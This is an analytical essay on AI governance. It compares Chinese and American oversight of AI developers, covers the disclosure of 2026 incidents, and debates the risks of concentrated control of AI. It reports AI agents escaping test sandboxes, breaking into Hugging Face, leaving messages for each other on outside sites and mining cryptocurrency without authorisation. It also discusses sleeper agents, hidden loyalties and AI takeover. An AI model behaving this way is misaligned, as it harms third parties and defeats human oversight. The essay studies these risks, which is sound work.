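The CNAS and Carnegie accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a register of models and a compulsory assessment could serve either censorship or safety, depending on what the assessors look for. The KGB had many informers at Chernobyl, but they were looking for the wrong faults. Chinese assessors so far seem to look mostly at content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference in July 2026, reports that regulators still concentrate on politically sensitive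 output and that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

*Red Lines* has some weaknesses as evidence about accidents. Remler assesses threats to American national security, such as espionage and influence campaigns, and leaves uncontrolled AI behaviour largely to other researchers. He also overstates his case in places. He concludes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, shortly after reporting that recent models from Alibaba and Moonshot refuse most harmful questions about biology.

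### Who chooses the risk

The riskiest Chinese choice is probably releasing open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, even if releasing them proves to be a mistake.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. The next day Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), although he warned about AI's risks in the same speech. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not regard the open release of Kimi K3, or of comparable models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, as an unacceptable risk. That seems right, since the government could easily have stopped the releases.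 Open release also wins Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad.

The Chinese government may not continue to support open models, as Meinhardt and Nong warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Since then, Zhipu has released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and the government has introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China*, does not expect the controls to end open release.

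In the United States, companies make most of these choices themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI tested some of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test. In KTVU's report *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to talk of an AI "going rogue" and said that switching off safeguards is a human decision. Other experts in the report stressed that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Both points seem fair, but only Cools's is about who took the risk.

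The US federal government has sometimes acted as a veto point. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to delay the general release of new models because officials feared the models could help attackers break into essential infrastructure, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*. In June 2026, while the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The elected US government was more cautious than China's that month, although the comparison is imperfect because GLM-5.2 matched an earlier Anthropic model, not the ones under review. The president's own officials gave rise to that caution, without a vote in Congress.

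### Who finds the problems

Chinese developers publish little about their safety testing. Remler found that documents from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu give at best a cursory overview of security, and that no Chinese technical paper on a model mentions testing for biological risks. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that DeepSeek says it has testers attack its models throughout development, and that Alibaba and Tencent have published safety principles. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how well these measures work.

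The Chinese government has not filled the gap. The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not test models itself, though some of its member institutions do. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited companies to register for safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Remler says the academy publishes its results in brief, without naming the companies.

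Much of the best public evidence therefore comes from outsiders. Remler cites a benchmark that measures how often a model refuses harmful questions about biology. Several companies' scores on it fell sharply when they released new versions of their models.

| Developer | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 98% | 6% |
| ByteDance | 96% | 7% |
| MiniMax | 34% | under 1% |

The scores recovered only after the benchmark results became public. Remler thinks the companies were adjusting their models to the published test. That is possible, but they did at least respond to criticism. American government testers found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

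Open weights make some of this scrutiny possible, because a foreign laboratory can download a model and test it without permission. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could test a Chernobyl-type reactor before 1986. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI attack after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. The Chinese government also tolerates some criticism at home. Concordia AI, which has an office in Beijing, runs a public monitor of frontier models and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

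American AI companies publish more than Chinese ones. In December 2025 the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of every Chinese company it rated. Employees of American companies can also criticise them in public. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI might kill everyone, and that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. Neither man could stop a project by speaking out.

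### How long disclosure took

Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. The company found three cases by searching 141,000 records of past tests, then announced a fourth in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the delay occurred because Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed some. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

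| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company learned | When the company told the public | From event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | When it searched its records | 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |

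OpenAI disclosed what its models had done about a day after finding out, and Anthropic disclosed its fourth breach less than six weeks after discovering it. The longer delays came before discovery, when the companies did not know what their own systems had done. At Sverdlovsk and Kyshtym, by contrast, the authorities knew of an accident quickly and hid it. A company that takes seven months to notice a break-in has a serious problem giving timely warning, even if it is honest afterwards. Hugging Face noticed the attack on itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its models were responsible.

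These lags also rely on the companies' own accounts of when they found out. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI had reason to worry well before 20 July.

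The number of incidents is just as uncertain. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, while Anthropic had announced four. Most of the tens of thousands may be trivial. Six independent investigators found, for example, that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten more outside websites, including a teacher's chemistry site. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

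Few comparable incidents at Chinese laboratories have become public. This may be because few happened or because companies and officials disclosed little, and the public record does not show which. A lack of reports is good evidence of safety only where incidents usually become public. If ten serious incidents had happened in China and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9^10 ≈ 35%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 0.1%.

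Chinese developers have spoken publicly about some incidents, however. Around the end of 2025, researchers connected with Alibaba reported in a technical paper that an agent had made an unauthorised outside connection during training and used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Moonshot announced a review in 2026 after outside researchers got dangerous instructions from its models. American companies also run more of the most advanced systems, so they may have had more incidents to disclose.

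### Pauses and promises

Both American companies stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause on its most capable models. It later shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

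These corrections took days or weeks, whereas Lysenko's theories and leaded petrol lasted for decades. But the same executives who had chosen the risk decided when to stop and when the danger had passed. A company can also withdraw a promise to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts, in which racing states invest in safety only as far as their lead allows. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change and said that the industry's published safety frameworks have "weak teeth".

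The heads of several American companies called for slower progress in September, but neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Although he was elected, this would leave the public relying on one man's judgement. An editorial in *China Daily* called the executives' proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

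### Who controls the companies

Khlaaf and Myers West regard AI developers as pockets of concentrated power inside a democracy. That description fits developers controlled by their founders better than it fits others. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. The 2025 safety index put Meta and xAI in the same lower tier as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with major gaps in risk disclosure and whistleblower policies. But it put Google DeepMind in the top tier, even though Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Google's parent company. The index covers too few companies to show that founder control makes a developer careless.

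Anthropic and OpenAI were both set up to restrain their leaders. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, but the company still abandoned its pause pledge. The formal power to dismiss a leader does little to restrain him if the organisation cannot function without him. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. By contrast, when the Soviet Central Committee removed Khrushchev, he never returned to power.

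OpenAI now has a stronger check as a result of outside oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to approve its October 2025 restructuring, and as part of the settlement, a safety committee of the board can halt the release of a model. The committee's independence is uncertain because its members are directors, but shareholders have no similar power over a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

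A few executives at these companies can expose people to a risk they never agreed to, much as in a system where power is concentrated. Once something has gone wrong, however, outsiders can act independently, as they can in a plural system. Hugging Face could announce the attack without asking OpenAI, independent investigators could add to OpenAI's account, and a state government could take the company to court. The secret weapons programmes of the Cold War faced no such scrutiny for decades.

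Chinese companies have powerful founders too. Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek as an offshoot of his own hedge fund and has met Xi. But the party can overrule him whenever it likes. That could make DeepSeek safer than a founder-controlled American company if the party took a danger seriously. So far, the party has encouraged him on open weights rather than overruling him.

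## Whether the historical record applies to concentrated control of AI

The historical cases suggest that a small group with a monopoly on advanced AI would probably ignore warnings, hide accidents and keep bad policies going, as rulers with few checks on them have done. If so, preventing that monopoly would also lower the risk of losing control of AI, meaning that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them.

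The argument works only if the causes of those earlier mistakes would also be present in an AI project. A ruler with millions of obedient AI workers might be much better informed than Stalin was, and also much harder to stop.

### The case against a monopoly

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group might gain such power. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. A chief executive could also make AI systems secretly loyal to him, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the systems they help design, eventually including some that control weapons. Or a few executives and officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Forethought thinks such a coup could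 happen in a democracy or an autocracy, and that the risk is significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier of AI development.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds two slower routes. An AI company could become so rich that governments depend on it for revenue, and the people who control AI advisers and news could keep everyone else from understanding what was happening. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone attempting something that large has so far had to persuade many others to help, and an AI workforce would remove that need.

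Some of these premises rest on history. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside, but they almost never happen in mature democracies. Small groups with unchecked power have committed some of the worst atrocities, such as the Khmer Rouge's killing of a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. The other premises are predictions about technology: that AI can replace most of those soldiers and workers, that it may improve itself fast enough to give one developer a lasting lead, and that testers may fail to detect hidden loyalties. The last prediction has some evidence behind it, because researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

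The historical premises are mainly about tyranny, including deliberate killing by regimes such as the Khmer Rouge, so they are weak evidence about whether a monopolist would accidentally lose control of AI. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would reduce or increase other risks from AI on balance. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people could use AI to make a biological weapon. But the struggle to become that developer might make everyone involved more reckless.

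A better argument for linking the two risks does not depend on history. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Tom Davidson as observing that an AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover follow nearly the same steps. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for a small group or for itself. An audit that looks for hidden loyalties might therefore also find hidden goals. Forethought adds that plotters might unknowingly use AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and that their coup might succeed but the AI would then remove them too. This is a fairly strong case for auditing models, but auditors could do that whether one project or several were developing AI.

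### Herd's case for concentrated power

Seth Herd rejects the comparison with past rulers in his LessWrong post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd 2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Herd argues that rulers have always been insecure, because losing power could mean death or torture for them and their families. They have also been badly informed, because their advisers had reasons to flatter them. In his view, a loyal and honest superintelligence would remove both problems.

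Herd expects most rulers to behave well once fear and flattery are gone, because he thinks most people wish others more good than harm and such a ruler could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. He also writes that "secure power probably purifies", by which he means that decades or centuries of safety and honest advice would improve the ruler's character.

He supports this by claiming that incompetence and ignorance caused most of the suffering under dictatorships. One of his examples is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. The official slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later output, and he killed himself in disgrace. Herd also says that badly managed famines killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that rulers did not want but accepted. That ratio is almost certainly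 too high. The Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million people, but Nazi Germany alone murdered far more than 3 million.

Herd worries more about wide distribution of AI than about a single ruler. If many people had AI that could invent weapons or build still stronger AI, the world would need a defence against every weapon any of them invented. He compares such AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". Only very thorough surveillance could prevent misuse, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that distributing AI was meant to avoid. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about technologies that could destroy civilisation. Herd does not apply this argument to today's open models, which he thinks probably make the world safer.

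Herd gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it for as long as he wants. He gives a 1–10% chance that the person is so cruel that the outcome is horrible, and even 1% is an enormous risk when that person could rule the world indefinitely. Both figures are his own judgement. He says his uncertainty is large, he has found almost no other close analysis of the question, and it would be safer not to build such AI until people understand it better.

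Herd's essay grew out of *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it 2026), a debate with the LessWrong user cousin_it in which the two revised their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds. cousin_it's main example is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Since the ruler was the same man in the same circumstances, cousin_it attributes the difference to how little power the Congolese had. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone. He likewise explains the destruction of Native Americans as a fight over land. cousin_it doubts that abundance would help people the ruler did not need, because the ruler could always find something he would rather have in their place.

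Other readers objected to Herd's view of human nature. One summed up the essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried", and argued that a person who will hurt others for a small gain is already evil, whether or not he enjoys it. Another, replying to the debate, thought comfort would make a ruler complacent, because people often improve only when they have to. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a different reason to avoid a single ruler. It estimates that the best future would need about 10,000 to 1 million powerholders, if they differed from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

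Herd is right that no ruler has ever been both completely secure and honestly advised, so no historical case can directly refute him. But Mao was very hard to remove in 1959, and he still punished Peng Dehuai for giving him accurate information. Herd expects rulers to find it harder to deceive themselves with a superintelligence, because they would have to order it to flatter them and would remember doing so. But he concedes in a footnote that people's dislike of difficult questions will lead them to give that order.

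The larger problem is that Herd's argument applies only after most of the danger of losing control has passed. Herd's ruler already has a superintelligence that obeys him, so somebody must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Before then, the head of an AI project has rivals to fear and relies on systems that, as Herd accepts, are still very prone to flattery, so he lacks both the security and the honest advice that the argument requires.

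Herd argues separately that, in this earlier period, every extra project gives somebody another chance to build a misaligned superintelligence. He says that without this worry he would be undecided between concentrating AI and spreading it widely.

### Whether the old causes of failure would still operate

Subordinates have withheld bad news mainly out of fear, which AI systems need not have. In the earlier example, four managers who each passed on 70% of warnings let only 24% reach the top. Four AI systems that each passed on 98% would let through about 92% (0.98⁴). But if all four were copies of a model with hidden goals, they might suppress every warning about their own behaviour, and the leader would learn of every fault except the most dangerous one. A misaligned AI might deceive people deliberately, unlike the instruments at Windscale, which were just badly placed.

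AI would therefore probably make this cause of failure weaker for ordinary hazards but stronger for loss of control, at least while a project relies on AI to check AI. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in 2026, when the AI agent searching its test records missed some break-ins that staff then had to find.

The lack of veto points would probably become a worse problem. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* notes that anyone seizing power has had to win over soldiers who could refuse and officials who could delay. Democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and dispersed veto points, all of which depend on a plotter needing other people. For now, a reckless AI project also needs other people, and its engineers can object or resign.

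Suppose a reckless order needs twenty people to cooperate, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. If copies of a single model with the same 10% chance of refusing fill all twenty posts, they all comply or all refuse, so the order succeeds 90% of the time.

Designers could also build models that refuse such orders more reliably than human staff would. If a model refused 99% of the time, an order would have a 1% chance of success. But somebody has to decide what the model will refuse, and a leader has an obvious interest in that decision. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

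AI could also make rulers care less about their people. Governments now have an incentive to keep citizens healthy and productive, because those citizens pay taxes. Hadshar warns that this incentive would disappear if AI companies supplied nearly all of the revenue. Oil revenue seems to have had a similar effect on some dictators. Herd replies that such a ruler could easily afford to be generous. That may be true, but the ruler would also lose almost nothing by being cruel.

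Indifference matters less for loss of control, because an AI takeover would threaten the ruler as well. His incentives could still differ from everyone else's. If he values his present position at 80, control of the world at 100 and an AI takeover at 0, he would gamble on winning control as long as the chance of a takeover was below 20%. A person whose life would be no better under his rule would have no reason to accept even a 1% chance.

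A monopoly would probably increase secrecy, because fewer people outside the project would understand the technology. AI could also replace the staff who might have gone to a newspaper. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a few companies are already coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced AI. He would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete. Some secrecy does protect the public, since thieves could use a stolen model for anything. But Hugging Face was able to announce the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did only because an outside company had the skill to recognise it.

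A complete monopoly on AI would end rivalry, but the contest to become the monopolist would probably be worse than past arms races, since the losers might never catch up. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) writes that if people expect a single AI system to end up in control, it makes sense for them to work on alignment while trying to build that system first, and to give up only as much safety as they must to win. Beren adds that this amount is very hard to judge when nobody knows how far ahead the others are. A developer who overestimates their rivals will give up more safety than necessary, as the United States did when it built missiles to match a Soviet force that barely existed.

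### One project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge all western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project, or close every project except the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), is that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. The table sorts their main points by the same causes of failure and adds the danger that any one of several projects can act alone.

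| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | Fewer outside experts could expose malpractice | Competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems |
| Veto points | A powerful project could ignore the checks on it | More independent centres of power, but each can take a risk alone |
| Indifference to outsiders | Little incentive to sell the best AI widely | Competition gives more people access |
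| Secrecy | Probably better security, but a more tempting target | More systems to protect, though governments could set standards |
| Rivalry | No race between western projects, but China might speed up | A race that regulation could slow |

Merging the American projects could make the race with China safer or more dangerous. It would pool their computing power, which might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety. But China might merge its own projects in response or try harder to steal the American models. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. If a merger raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety would fall from 0.60 to 0.44 despite the longer lead.

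A commenter on the LessWrong version of the analysis thought it left out an important argument for a single project. The commenter compared each project to a draw from Bostrom's urn of inventions and argued for as few draws as possible, because one misaligned AI could do more harm than an aligned one could repair. Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a way to align advanced AI, or by showing convincingly that ordinary training methods produce AI that seeks power.

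These two positions can give opposite answers from the same numbers. Suppose that each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment.

| Chance of avoiding disaster | One project | Five independent projects | Five projects that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one success is enough | 40% | 92% | 40% |
| If every project must succeed | 40% | 1% | 40% |

AI companies use broadly similar training methods, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes. The number of projects may therefore matter less than either side supposes.

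The commenter also doubted that companies would share an alignment method, because sharing it would give competitors valuable secrets. Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge is some evidence for this pessimism. A later comment, written after OpenAI released its o3 model, moved somewhat towards the view that companies will deploy misaligned AI and customers will complain but still use it.

Davidson thinks that one good project can save the rest now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse, with one bad project dooming the rest, once AI can design weapons able to end the world. If he is right, the best number of projects may fall over time. That would be awkward for a government, which would have to create a monopoly just when the monopoly was becoming most powerful.

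The commenter and Davidson disagree partly because they define centralisation differently. The commenter counts strict regulation of who can train which models as centralisation, while Davidson uses the word only for a single project with sole control of the technology. Both could accept several projects that need a common body's approval before they train much more capable AI. Hadshar and Davidson suggest this arrangement, and it fits the earlier veto calculation because it adds a check without putting all the AI in one group's hands. They also suggest limiting a single project to basic training and safety tests and requiring it to share its models with several companies. They think having a good version of either plan matters more than the number of projects.

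A coalition of countries could also divide control of one project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first developer of AGI becomes, in effect, a world government, and argues that this strengthens the case for a temporary project under several democracies rather than under a company or a single state. In an interview recorded in February 2026, Robert Wiblin and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why such a coalition would be safer than any single actor. Governments failed to put atomic energy under joint control after 1945, but they were trying to include the Soviet Union. A coalition of allies would be easier to form, but it would still leave China outside and racing to develop AGI.

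### Whether AI would erode democracy's advantages

AI could also weaken democracies compared with autocracies. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracy spread and finds that rulers often shared power because they needed willing soldiers for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and, as industry grew, educated workers. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Rulers would have less reason to bargain with their citizens if robots did the fighting and AI did the skilled work.

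Von Knebel also writes that democracies have tended to outperform autocracies in economic growth, war, and the use of information to make decisions. One study he cites found that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but other studies found no such link. Von Knebel expects AI to help autocrats process information, which has been one of their main weaknesses.

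Better information might have prevented some of the historical disasters. AI that tracked crops by satellite could have shown China's planners within weeks that their grain quotas were too high for the 1959 harvest. Better information would have helped less with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, because the military already knew what its laboratory made and chose not to warn anyone. AI might make an autocrat much better at the tasks he cares about without making him any more willing to admit an accident.

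Democracies' clearest advantage in past accidents was that reporters, courts and campaigners could force out the basic facts. They did not need the bargaining power of soldiers or factory workers to do this. A court can demand a company's documents even if AI does all of the company's work, as long as the government still enforces the court's orders. Von Knebel's argument is an indirect reason to doubt that this enforcement would continue, since a government that no longer needs its citizens has less to lose by defying the courts.

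The change could also favour democracy. Hadshar notes that AI could make governments more transparent and help them learn what citizens want. How fast the change will come is very uncertain. She cites a survey, already somewhat dated, in which leading researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2116. Several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. If they are right, democracies will have much less time to protect their courts and newspapers.
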